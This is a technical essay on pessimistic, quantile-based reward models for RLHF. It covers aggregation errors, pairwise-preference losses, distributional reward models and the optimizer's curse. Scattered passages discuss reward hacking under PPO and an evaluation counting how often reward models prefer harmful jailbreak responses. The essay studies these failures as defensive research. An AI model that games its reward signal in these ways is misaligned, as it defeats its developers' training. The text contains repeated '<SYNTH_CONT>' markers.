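A developer could still use a low quantile from QRM as a reward, but the formula that combines the attributes takes a weighted sum of their quantiles. That sum is guaranteed to equal the same quantile of the attributes' weighted sum only if the attributes rise and fall together, so that whoever gives the lowest mark for helpfulness also gives the lowest for safety and everything else.

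Suppose raters score a response 0 or 1 on two equally weighted attributes, helpfulness and safety. Half the raters find it helpful but unsafe, and the other half find it safe but useless. Every rater's total is 0.5, so every quantile of the total is also 0.5. But at every level below one half, each attribute's quantile is 0, so the formula gives 0. It penalises the response for a disagreement that cancels out in the total.

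Attributes that vary independently cause a milder version of the same error. With nineteen equally weighted, independent attributes of this kind, the formula still gives 0, but the true 0.05-quantile of the total is 0.32 because good marks on some attributes usually offset bad marks on others.

The formula can overestimate the true quantile. Suppose each of two attributes is 0 for 4 per cent of raters and 1 for the rest, and no rater marks both as 0. The 0.05-quantile of each attribute is 1, so the formula gives 1. But 8 per cent of raters give a total of 0.5, so the true 0.05-quantile is 0.5. A response with several rare flaws can therefore get a perfect "pessimistic" score, which in this example is higher than the mean of 0.96.

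This error does not affect the mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however the attributes vary together. RewardBench and the training of the gating network both rely on the mean, so they could not have revealed the error, but it does affect the exponential utility. Dorka also calls the combined result a mixture distribution, which it is not. If one attribute is always 0.2 and the other always 0.8, an equal mixture takes each value half the time, whereas the formula always gives 0.5.

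A better formula would require further assumptions, given the available data. As Wang and colleagues note, each example has labels for only some of the 19 attributes. A safety label from one dataset and a helpfulness rating from another do not show how safety and helpfulness vary together. To estimate a quantile of the total, a developer needs raters who score every relevant attribute of the same response. With fixed weights, the developer can then compute each rater's total and fit the quantile to those totals.

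### Few raters and coarse scales

Disagreement between people motivated QRM, but Dorka leaves training on conflicting ratings of the same response to future work. Much of the spread that QRM predicts must therefore come from different responses for which the frozen network produces similar features. Suppose it produces the same features for two equally common kinds of response, one that every rater would score 0.9 and one that every rater would score 0.3. The fitted 0.05-quantile is then 0.3 for both, even though raters agree about each. Collecting more ratings will not change this, but features that separate the two kinds might.

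Averaged labels have the opposite effect. In a dataset that records one average per response, B appears as a single 3.4, and a network that fits this label well predicts 3.4 at every τ. Averaging discards much real disagreement. In HelpSteer2's repeated ratings, which use a scale from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found that 43 per cent of responses had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24 per cent had both low and high ratings.

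Even raw ratings give little information about the lower tail of opinion on a single response. Three randomly chosen raters have a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of including nobody from the lowest tenth of opinion, and a developer would need 22 raters for a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. The network therefore has to estimate the tail by pooling similar responses, as QRM's linear regressions do. A large network trained for many passes over the data may instead memorise each response's single rating, and its prediction then again stops depending on τ. Wang and colleagues list unstable tails and quantile crossing among QRM's weaknesses.

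Noisy labels can also create a lower tail even when the true chance of success is known exactly. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) trains quantile outputs on process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. Each label is the share of correct answers among eight continuations of a partial solution. If the true chance of success is exactly one half, the 0.1-quantile of that share is 0.25, so a network that estimated the true chance perfectly would still have to predict 0.25 for that quantile to minimise the loss. More continuations per label would bring the quantile closer to one half.

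The problem is worse on coarse scales. When the label is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), the 0.05-quantile is 0 if at least 5 per cent of the labels are 0. A response that 6 per cent of raters call unsafe therefore gets the same score as one that 90 per cent call unsafe, while their means are 0.94 and 0.10. Using nineteen quantile levels instead of a single low one can recover most of that difference.

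Scales with more grades may behave similarly. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators rated effort, evidence and grounding from 1 to 5, and over 85 per cent of their ratings were a 1 or a 5. Even when raters use the whole scale, the low quantile of a five-point rating can take only five values, except when the loss is flat between two grades. Among hundreds of candidate responses, many would then tie for the best score. A real network outputs continuous numbers, so its fitting errors would break these ties, and best-of-N would partly select for the errors that pessimism is supposed to guard against.

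### Successors and the missing test

Developers still build reward models with quantile outputs, but they rarely use the lowest output as the reward. Dorka later released a 27-billion-parameter QRM that predicts 19 quantiles for each of five HelpSteer2 attributes and again uses the mean as its score.

The closest successor is by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train several quantiles with the pinball loss and adjust the interval between a lower and an upper one on held-out ratings, until it contains the intended share of them. The policy's reward is the median. The width of the interval matters only afterwards, when GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each response with the average of its group. Pan and colleagues convert the width into a noise variance and multiply the comparison by

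signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

If the two variances are equal, the response has half its usual influence. The factor is never negative, so training still reinforces an over-rated response that scores above the average, only more slowly. The factor also reduces the penalty on an uncertain response that scores below the average, whereas pessimism would lower the scores of both responses.

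Pan and colleagues measure how well the model predicts ratings. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the same series, its predictions explained 54 per cent of the variance in the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals, compared with 36 per cent for an ordinary model on a random half. They promise less reward hacking in the abstract, but they report no policy training and leave broader tests of online RLHF to future work.

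Park and colleagues use a low quantile to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it takes about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts to get at least one correct answer with probability C. For C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. They use the predicted 0.1-quantile as p, so that they rarely sample too few, and let the uncorrected reward model choose among the results. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 85.4 per cent when every problem received 64 samples, and 83.7 per cent when this method used 23 per cent as many. A lower prediction leads to more samples, and so to stronger selection by the uncorrected model.

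*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) extends this approach to eleven levels, but only as a baseline for a method that does not fix the levels in advance. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) belongs to a different line of work, in which "quantile" means a response's rank among the reference policy's responses. The closest work to using a single skewed loss is in offline reinforcement learning, where *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (2024) applies the squared version of that loss to estimates of long-run return.

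Wang and colleagues come closer to testing whether penalising the spread of scores helps selection. Their reward model samples scores from a distribution, and they rank responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. Against benchmark labels, this beat the plain mean in all nine best-of-N settings, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With 32 candidates on tasks that have checkable answers, the penalty raised accuracy from 57.6 to 57.8 per cent. Best-of-32 is mild optimisation, about 2.5 nats, and accuracy under the plain mean was still rising at that point, so there was no decline for the penalty to prevent.

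As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would train a reward model on ratings with a single low τ, optimise against it with increasing strength and track a gold reward. The gold model used by Gao and colleagues would not suit this test because it gives each response one fixed score. The 0.1-quantile and the mean of a response's scores are then the same, and the scores would look spread out to a proxy only where it fails to tell responses apart. A panel of varied judges would supply real disagreement, and their average rating could serve as the gold reward. Experimenters could then fit one proxy to the mean of the panel's ratings and another to the 0.1-quantile, and compare where the gold reward peaks. They would also need a proxy fitted to the median, because the pinball loss limits the influence of extreme ratings at any τ, and that alone might move the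 peak.

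## Can the loss be trained on pairwise preferences?

Most preference data record only which of two responses a judge chose, so they contain no rating to compare with the reward model's prediction in the pinball loss. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that the preference information in such a dataset amounts to one number per pair, the probability that one response beats the other.

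A developer can still try to introduce a skew in the win-or-lose label, in the noise in the comparison, or in the noise in each response's utility, meaning the value a judge places on it. In each case, the skew cancels out or changes only the spacing of the rewards. A developer can also learn a distribution of utilities for each response and use a low quantile of it as the reward. This can change the ranking of responses, and it did well in one experiment, but comparisons alone do not fully determine the distributions.

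### The pinball loss on a win-or-lose label

Code the label as 1 if response a beats response b and as 0 if it loses, and let p be the probability of a win. For a prediction q between 0 and 1, the expected pinball loss is

τ · p · (1 − q) + (1 − τ) · (1 − p) · q.

The expected loss has a constant slope in q of 1 − τ − p, so the best prediction is 1 if p exceeds 1 − τ and 0 if p is smaller. As with safe-or-unsafe ratings, the predictions lose all gradation. At τ = 0.1, a response that wins 89 per cent of the time gets a prediction of 0, the same as one that never wins.

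Econometricians encountered this problem with Charles Manski's 1975 maximum score estimator, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the sign of a score. Volgushev (2013), in *Smoothed quantile regression processes for binary response models*, notes that Manski extended it from the median to other quantiles in 1985. Alejo and Montes-Rojas (2021), in *Quantile Regression under Limited Dependent Variable*, write it as the pinball loss on a 0/1 label. At τ = 0.1, each predicted win adds 0.1 to the objective being maximized if it is correct and subtracts 0.9 if it is wrong. Doubling every score changes no prediction, so the analyst has to fix the scale by convention. The objective is also a step function, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, and gradient descent can't optimize it. Joel Horowitz and Gregory Kordas later replaced the steps with a smooth curve.

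A reward model would normally supply q as σ(Δ), where Δ = r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the margin. In that case τ has no effect at all. Preference datasets list the chosen response first, so every label is 1 and no prediction can be an over-estimate. The loss on each comparison is τ · (1 − σ(margin)), and τ only rescales it. If the developer instead enters every pair in both orders, the terms add up to

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

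which does not contain τ. Under either format, the best margin is infinitely large in favour of whichever response wins more than half the time.

### A quantile of the utility difference

Binary quantile regression assumes that a continuous quantity lies behind the label. In a comparison, this is the latent utility difference

z = Δ + ε,

and response a wins if z is positive. The noise ε has an asymmetric Laplace distribution whose τ-quantile is zero, so Δ is the τ-quantile of z. Kordas introduced the quantile version in 2006, and Dries Benoit and Dirk Van den Poel gave it a Bayesian form in 2012.

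Ojha and Rahman (2020), in *Do Online Courses Provide an Equal Educational Value*, applied the method to a survey of 1,591 Americans, about 32 per cent of whom said an online course is worth as much as a classroom course. They interpreted z as the utility of the online course minus that of the classroom course. Song, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Quantile Regression for Misclassified Binary Data*, extended the model to labels that respondents may have misreported.

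The win probability follows from the distribution function of the noise. Response a wins if ε exceeds −Δ. With the scale set to 1, the probability is

- G(Δ) = 1 − τ · e^(−(1−τ)Δ) for Δ ≥ 0
- G(Δ) = (1 − τ) · e^(−τ|Δ|) for Δ < 0

In *Generalized Bayes inference on a linear personalized minimum clinically important difference*, Wu and Martin (2022) derive the same two branches for patients who report whether a treatment helped, again only as a working model.

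At Δ = 0 the formula gives 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, two responses with equal rewards would each have a 90 per cent chance of beating the other. The probabilities for the two orders do not sum to one at other margins either. At Δ = 5, a beats b with probability 0.999 and b beats a with probability 0.546. This is harmless for the survey, because the question always put the online course first, but two sampled responses have no natural order.

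Suppose the developer removes the arbitrariness by training on both orders. Write G with a subscript for its quantile level. The formulas give

1 − G_τ(−Δ) = G_(1−τ)(Δ),

so a comparison entered both ways contributes the loss

−log G_τ(m) − log G_(1−τ)(m),

where m is the winner's margin over the loser. Exchanging τ and 1 − τ only exchanges the two terms. A developer who asks for the 0.1-quantile and one who asks for the 0.9-quantile train the same reward model. If a wins 90 per cent of the time, both fit a margin of 5.4, and at even odds both fit zero.

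The usual data format, with the chosen response always first, keeps only the first term. For a response that wins with probability p of at least one half, the best margin is then

Δ = log(τ + (1 − τ) · p/(1 − p)) / (1 − τ).

As τ approaches zero, this becomes log(p/(1 − p)), the Bradley–Terry margin. At p = 0.9, the margins are 2.2 for Bradley–Terry, 2.3 for τ = 0.1 and 5.9 for τ = 0.9. For every τ, the margin is zero at p = 0.5 and grows with p. So τ changes how far apart the rewards are, but it does not give a risky response a lower reward than a safe one it usually beats.

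No other loss on the margin would help, because a lower bound on a − b is an upper bound on b − a. Suppose a is preferred to b 70 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.1, solving G(Δ) = 0.7 gives −2.5 as the low quantile of a − b, and solving G(Δ) = 0.3 gives −11.0 as the low quantile of b − a. Both are pessimistic, since each allows for the chance that the response named first is the worse one. But if r(a) − r(b) is −2.5, then r(b) − r(a) must be +2.5, so a single score per response cannot produce both quantiles. A network that takes both responses as input and outputs a separate number for each order could, but it would not give a policy a reward to maximise.

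Even the values −2.5 and −11.0 come mostly from the assumed shape of the noise. Alejo and Montes-Rojas describe how to estimate the win probability, p, by fitting many quantile levels and counting the share at which the fitted quantile is positive. A complete set of quantiles for a pair therefore gives back p, which the data already contained. How far a quantile is from zero depends on the tails and scale of the noise. Song and colleagues fix the scale at 1 because yes-or-no data cannot determine it.

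### Skewed noise on each response

Perhaps the skew belongs in the utilities themselves. Suppose responses a and b have utilities μ(a) + ε(a) and μ(b) + ε(b), with independent noise drawn from the same asymmetric Laplace distribution. Each μ is then the τ-quantile of its response's utility, which is what a pessimistic reward model should output.

Write A = σ/τ for the average length of the upper tail and B = σ/(1 − τ) for that of the lower. Asymmetric Laplace noise has the same distribution as A·E₁ − B·E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are independent exponential variables with mean 1. In the difference between the two responses' noise, each exponential meets an independent copy of itself with the opposite sign:

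ε(a) − ε(b) = A(E₁ − E₁′) − B(E₂ − E₂′).

Both brackets are symmetric around zero, so the whole difference is too. For Δ = μ(a) − μ(b) ≥ 0, the win probability is

P(a beats b) = 1 − (A² · e^(−Δ/A) − B² · e^(−Δ/B)) / (2(A² − B²)).

At τ = ½ the two lengths are equal, and the formula must be evaluated as a limit. Replacing τ with 1 − τ swaps the lengths A and B, which leaves the probability unchanged. For example, with σ = 1 and Δ = 5, the lengths are 10 and 1.11 at τ = 0.1 and 1.11 and 10 at τ = 0.9, and the probability is 0.69 in both cases. A developer therefore cannot determine from any number of comparisons whether the network has learned the 0.1-quantile or the 0.9-quantile.

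The cancellation occurs with any noise distribution, not just the Laplace, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. The Bradley–Terry model is an example. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, it follows from adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward. The Gumbel distribution has a long upper tail, but the difference between two draws follows a symmetric logistic distribution.

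If the noise is equal across responses, ranking them by the τ-quantile gives the same order as ranking them by the mean, because the mean exceeds the τ-quantile by the same amount, A − B, for every response. A low quantile can reorder responses only if some have more spread than others, so the network has to learn the spread of each one.

### A distribution for every response

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained such networks on comparisons alone. They were concerned with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge followed. They prove that when hidden context is present, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory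 as the Borda count.

That ranking can differ from the ranking by mean utility. The first four columns of this table follow one of their examples, and the last column adds a low quantile.

| Response | Utility to judges | Mean | Average win probability | 0.05-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 2 |

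Option a has the highest mean, b the highest Bradley–Terry reward and c the highest low quantile. A developer who switches from a standard reward model to a low quantile therefore does more than move down from the mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two kinds of distribution. In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and treats its utility as normal. If a beats b, the loss is

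−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A larger spread on either response pulls the predicted preference towards even odds. In the categorical version, the network assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random draw for the winner exceeds an independent draw for the loser, with ties counted as half. Both versions aim at judgement spread, not model uncertainty.

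Their main experiment used HH-RLHF, which has separate halves for helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompts revealed the objective, because most of those in the harmlessness half tried to elicit bad behaviour. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original objective, it agreed with the human label 63 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models on the partly relabelled data.

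The learned spread reflected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between the predicted means accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in utility when the training data contained only helpfulness labels, 77 per cent when it contained only harmlessness labels, and 53 per cent when it contained both.

The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each came with a safe and a harmful response, written by ChatGPT and Claude. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agrees with human choices on the helpfulness test set.

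| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01-quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01-quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

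Scoring the categorical model by its 0.01-quantile instead of its mean cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged at 66.2 per cent. The standard model is a fairer baseline, because its jailbreak rate of 25.1 per cent was lower than those of the distributional models when they were scored by their means. Compared with the standard model, the categorical model scored by its 0.01-quantile ranked 25 harmful responses first instead of 47, and its helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower.

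This is evidence that a low quantile learned from comparisons can rank a risky response lower. But the setting suited the method, because the two objectives disagree about harmful but useful answers, and the relabelling ensured that the data contained many such disagreements. Siththaranjan and colleagues also did not train a policy. The harmful responses came from other chatbots and were not optimized to score highly under the reward model being tested.

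### What comparisons leave undetermined

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always identify which response has the higher mean utility, even from unlimited pairwise comparisons. Suppose every judge values response a at 0. In one case, half the judges value response b at 3 and the rest value it at −1. In another, half value b at 1 and the rest value it at −3. Judges prefer b to a half the time in both cases, but b's mean utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

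The 0.1-quantile does better in this example because b's is below a's in both cases. Applying the same increasing function to every utility changes no comparison and, as with ratings, preserves the order of the quantiles, though not always that of the means. For the normal model, Fang and colleagues prove that a developer can add a constant to every mean, or multiply all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, without changing any win probability. Neither operation changes the order of the low quantiles. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the undetermined constant doesn't affect the KL-regularised optimum either.

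The spread of the utilities is a more serious problem. Suppose two responses have normally distributed utilities with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their 0.1-quantiles lie 1.3 and 3.8 below the mean, so a pessimistic developer wants the first response. If the standard deviations are swapped, the developer wants the second. Each response is equally likely to win the comparison in both cases, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

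Counting unknowns gives the amount of data needed in general. For n responses to one prompt, the normal model has 2n unknowns, a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Fang and colleagues show that two of these are free, which leaves 2n − 2 to estimate from n(n − 1)/2 pairwise win probabilities. Two responses give two unknowns and one probability, and three responses give four unknowns and three probabilities. The counts first match at four responses, with six of each, and even then every win probability must be estimated well. Many preference datasets have two responses per prompt and one judgement of each pair. A network trained on them has to infer the spread from patterns across prompts, so its architecture and training settings affect the spread it infers. In the experiments of Fang and colleagues, the fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated when the network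 learned from comparisons alone.

Both of Siththaranjan and colleagues' losses also treat the utilities of the two responses as independent draws, although one judge assesses both. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that if utilities are normal and may be correlated, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit any set of pairwise win probabilities for three or more responses. Choices among three responses remove this ambiguity. For example, suppose three responses have the same mean and spread, so every pairwise comparison is at even odds. Judges choosing among all three pick the last one a third of the time if the utilities are independent, but half the time if the first two are near-copies that judges always value alike. Three-way choices still cannot identify a component shared by all the utilities, such as a judge's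 general generosity.

Results from 2026 describe further ambiguities that more data of the same kind will not remove:

- *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers users with different preferences who each repeat a comparison a fixed number of times. Whatever that number, two populations exist that produce identically distributed data but call for opposite rankings.
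- *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that a scale and the reward differences it divides cannot both be recovered from comparison scores without further conditions. Comparing three responses in a loop, with known margins, is one arrangement that can supply them.
- *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for judges who pay little attention and fall back on default choices. Any rewards at all can then fit the observed win probabilities, given suitable defaults, and a larger network or a Bayesian prior does not resolve this.

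A reward model trained on such data still converges. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the real ones in KL divergence. In a simulation where no scores could reproduce the real preferences, the average error in the win probabilities was still 0.066 after 131,072 comparisons, compared with 0.028 where Bradley–Terry held. The scores had converged in both cases, so a developer who checked only for convergence would not have noticed the difference.

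### Comparing every response with a fixed baseline

The order of a pair stops being a problem if one side of the comparison is fixed. For each prompt, the developer could choose one baseline response, for instance from the reference policy, and ask judges whether each new response beats it. Each new response then has a single score, the τ-quantile of its advantage over the baseline. The developer never needs the reverse comparison, so the contradiction between a − b and b − a does not arise. Zero also has a definite meaning on this scale, since at τ = 0.1 a response scores above zero if it beats the baseline more than 90 per cent of the time.

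However, comparing responses with a single baseline is not enough to rank them pessimistically. If each response has only a win rate against that baseline, binary quantile regression converts the win rate into a score through G, which increases with the win rate at every quantile level τ. The responses are therefore ranked by win rate whichever τ the developer picks.

Comparing each response with several baselines of different quality solves this. Suppose all judges value a baseline at t. A response's τ-quantile is above t if the response beats that baseline with probability greater than 1 − τ, so a developer can locate the quantile by finding the best baseline that the response still beats that often. In the earlier rating example, all ten raters gave the steady response a 3, while the divisive response got two 1s and eight 4s. Suppose both are compared with baselines valued at 0.5, 2 and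 3.5.

| Baseline | Steady response wins | Divisive response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 80% |

At τ = 0.1, a response has to win more than 90 per cent of the time to pass. The steady response passes at 0.5 and 2, and the divisive one only at 0.5, so the steady response ranks higher. At τ = 0.3, the required win rate falls to 70 per cent, the divisive response passes everywhere, and the order reverses, as it did with the pinball loss on the ratings. The divisive response wins 80 per cent of direct comparisons with the steady one, so Bradley–Terry training would prefer it. Ranking by a low quantile thus amounts to ranking responses by how reliably they beat a mediocre one.

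Judges will value a real baseline differently, and this disagreement lowers the quantile of the advantage. A judge's generosity cancels if it applies to both responses. A single baseline also makes comparisons less efficient. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a set of comparisons links the responses to one another, and their bound on the error in Bradley–Terry margins is inversely proportional to this connectivity. Comparing everything with one baseline gives half the connectivity of comparing all pairs equally often, so the bound doubles.

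Fang and colleagues come closest to testing the idea. They add two labels to each response, which state whether its utility exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. Let w₁ and w₂ be the probabilities of exceeding them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points at which the standard normal distribution function equals w₁ and w₂. For normal utilities, the standard deviation and mean are

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s · z₁.

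If a response has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding 0 and a 30 per cent chance of exceeding 1, then s is 0.55 and r is 0.71. The 0.1-quantile, r − 1.28s, is zero, consistent with the 90 per cent chance of exceeding 0. The thresholds thus determine both the level and the spread, which comparisons did not determine.

They trained these models jointly on comparisons and threshold labels, using four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. A 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model trained on one of these datasets, MultiPref, scored 71.7 per cent on RewardBench. A normal model without thresholds scored 73.2, and the versions with thresholds scored between 78.4 and 82.1. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the threshold versions trained on MultiPref did worse than Bradley–Terry.

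Fang and colleagues then ran best-of-N using the quantile r + z·s as the proxy reward, where z is the standard normal quantile at the chosen level. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, provided the gold rewards. Responses selected using lower quantiles had higher average gold rewards. In PPO training, the normal model without thresholds soon degraded through reward hacking, while the versions with thresholds stayed stable.

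Part of the gain may come from the source of the threshold labels, which Fang and colleagues computed from the scores of an existing reward model or a strong language model rather than collecting them from people. Their reward models therefore also learned from a better judge, which could raise accuracy even if the spread were useless. Each response received one fixed pair of labels, so, as with a fixed gold score, the learned spread comes from responses that the network fails to tell apart rather than from disagreement. They compared quantile levels only in best-of-N, so the result does not show whether a low quantile remains reliable when a policy is trained against it.

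## When does a lower-quantile reward change the policy?

Even if the τ-quantile of every response's ratings is known exactly, using it in place of the mean changes the KL-regularised policy only if the gap between mean and quantile differs among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-N changes only if the new scores also rank a different response first. If ratings vary equally for every response, training at τ = 0.1 lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged.

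### Amounts that depend only on the prompt

Add an amount f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. The amount can be of any size and can differ from prompt to prompt. In the formula for the optimal policy, the weight of each response becomes

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) · exp(f(x)/β),

and the normaliser Z(x) grows by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β). The factor cancels, so the optimal policy stays as it was. This proof appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced a widely used way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper also rearranges the formula for the optimum into

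r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

which gives the converse. If two rewards have the same optimal policy, the first term is the same for both, so they can differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

For best-of-N the argument takes one line. All N candidates answer the same prompt, so each gains f(x) and their order does not change.

When judgements are equally spread for every response, switching from the mean to a low quantile lowers every score by the same amount. For normal ratings at τ = 0.1, that amount is 1.28 standard deviations. *Superquantile regression with applications to buffered reliability, uncertainty quantification, and conditional value-at-risk* (Rockafellar, Royset and Miranda, 2013) leaves linear models with identically distributed noise out of its discussion because an ordinary least-squares fit with a suitable shift is enough for them.

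A uniform shift in reward can affect other parts of a system even when it leaves the policy unchanged. For example, if the system refers a prompt to a person whenever the best score falls below a fixed threshold, lowering every score by the same amount leads to more referrals.

The spread of ratings can also differ between responses without changing which response ranks first. On a bounded scale, ratings near the top have little room to vary. Suppose ratings are normally distributed and their standard deviation falls by 0.3 points for every extra point of mean. The 0.1-quantile then rises by 1 + 1.28 × 0.3 = 1.38 points for every point of mean. Best-of-N picks the same response under either reward, but the KL-regularised policy moves as far with the quantile reward at β = 0.5 as it would with the mean reward at β = 0.36. The pessimistic reward leads to more optimisation here, so an experimenter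 should compare the two rewards at equal divergence rather than at equal β.

### The optimizer's curse

To see whether lower scores protect against over-estimates that get selected, drop the assumption of exact scores for now. Suppose N responses are equally good, and each score is the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Best-of-N then picks the response with the largest error, which averages 0.85 points for N = 3, 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100.

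Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) discusses both curses alongside best-of-N over-optimisation and cites the 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, where the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids totalled $370 million.

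If judgement spread is also 1 point for every response, training at τ = 0.1 lowers all the scores by 1.28.

| N | Winner's average excess | After subtracting 1.28 | τ that would remove the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.23 | 0.006 |

The lower-quantile scores are smaller, and for N up to 6 they are too low on average, but the same response wins in every column. To get an accurate score for the winner, a developer would have to shrink τ roughly in proportion to 1/N, and this would still select the same response.

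In this setting there is no better response to pick. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the decision is sound and only the estimate of its value is too high. Simulated results that Smith and Winkler (2007) published in a correction to their paper show the difference between overestimating an option's value and choosing the wrong option. With three options of equal value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, but choosing any of them loses no value. When the true values lie 1 standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. At 3 standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent.

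Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the mean m of a prior belief about how true values vary. In the normal case this is the formula of Gao and colleagues, which multiplies a score's distance from m by b = V/(V + W), where V is the variance of the true values and W that of the errors. Suppose both variances are 1 and N = 100. On average, the winner's score is then 3.55 points above the mean and its true value is 1.77 points above it. Subtracting 1.28 from the score leaves 2.27, still half a point too high. Shrinkage halves the score to the correct 1.77, and the same b works for every N. The analysis in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) implies that the chosen response gains 71 per cent of what perfect scores would have gained, with or without either adjustment.

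Unlike a shift, shrinkage changes the KL-regularised policy even when all scores are equally noisy. Multiplying every margin by b is equivalent to raising β to β/b, so when V = W the developer should double the KL penalty. The prior is hard to choose. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that recommends shrinkage, objected that the right prior was not obvious, and a prior fitted to ordinary responses may be wrong about the unusual ones that optimisation reaches.

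Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts by repeated trials, gives each option its own b, so that a precise score barely changes and a noisy one moves most of the way to the mean. For example, let m = 2 and V = 1. A response that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has b = 0.8 and an adjusted score of 2.8. One that scores 3.5 with an error variance of 4 has b = 0.2 and an adjusted score of 2.3.

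A low quantile can make a similar correction if it comes from the distribution of the errors. One reader of the essay described ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One estimate was 50 and had no error. The other nine could be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them was 60, although all nine boxes held 45. Picking the highest estimate loses five coins. At τ = 0.1, the quantile subtracts 11 coins from each uncertain estimate, so the box marked 60 scores 49, just below the certain box's 50. At τ = 0.2, it subtracts only 7, so the box marked 60 scores 53 and is picked again.

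A reward model trained on ratings with the pinball loss penalises spread in those ratings. When the developer knows the mean rating exactly, there is no over-estimate to correct, and the penalty only lowers the reward for responses that raters disagree about.

### Two responses with different spread

Let A and B now be two new responses with normally distributed ratings. A has mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.2, and B has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.0. They are equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 0.5. The odds of B to A under the optimal policy are

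exp((reward of B − reward of A)/β).

With means as rewards, the policy produces B exp(0.5/0.5) = 2.72 times as often as A. The 0.1-quantiles are 2.0 − 1.28 × 0.2 = 1.74 for A and 2.5 − 1.28 × 1.0 = 1.22 for B. With these as rewards, the ratio falls to exp(−0.525/0.5) = 0.35, so A is nearly three times as common as B. Best-of-N would switch from B to A whenever both were among the candidates.

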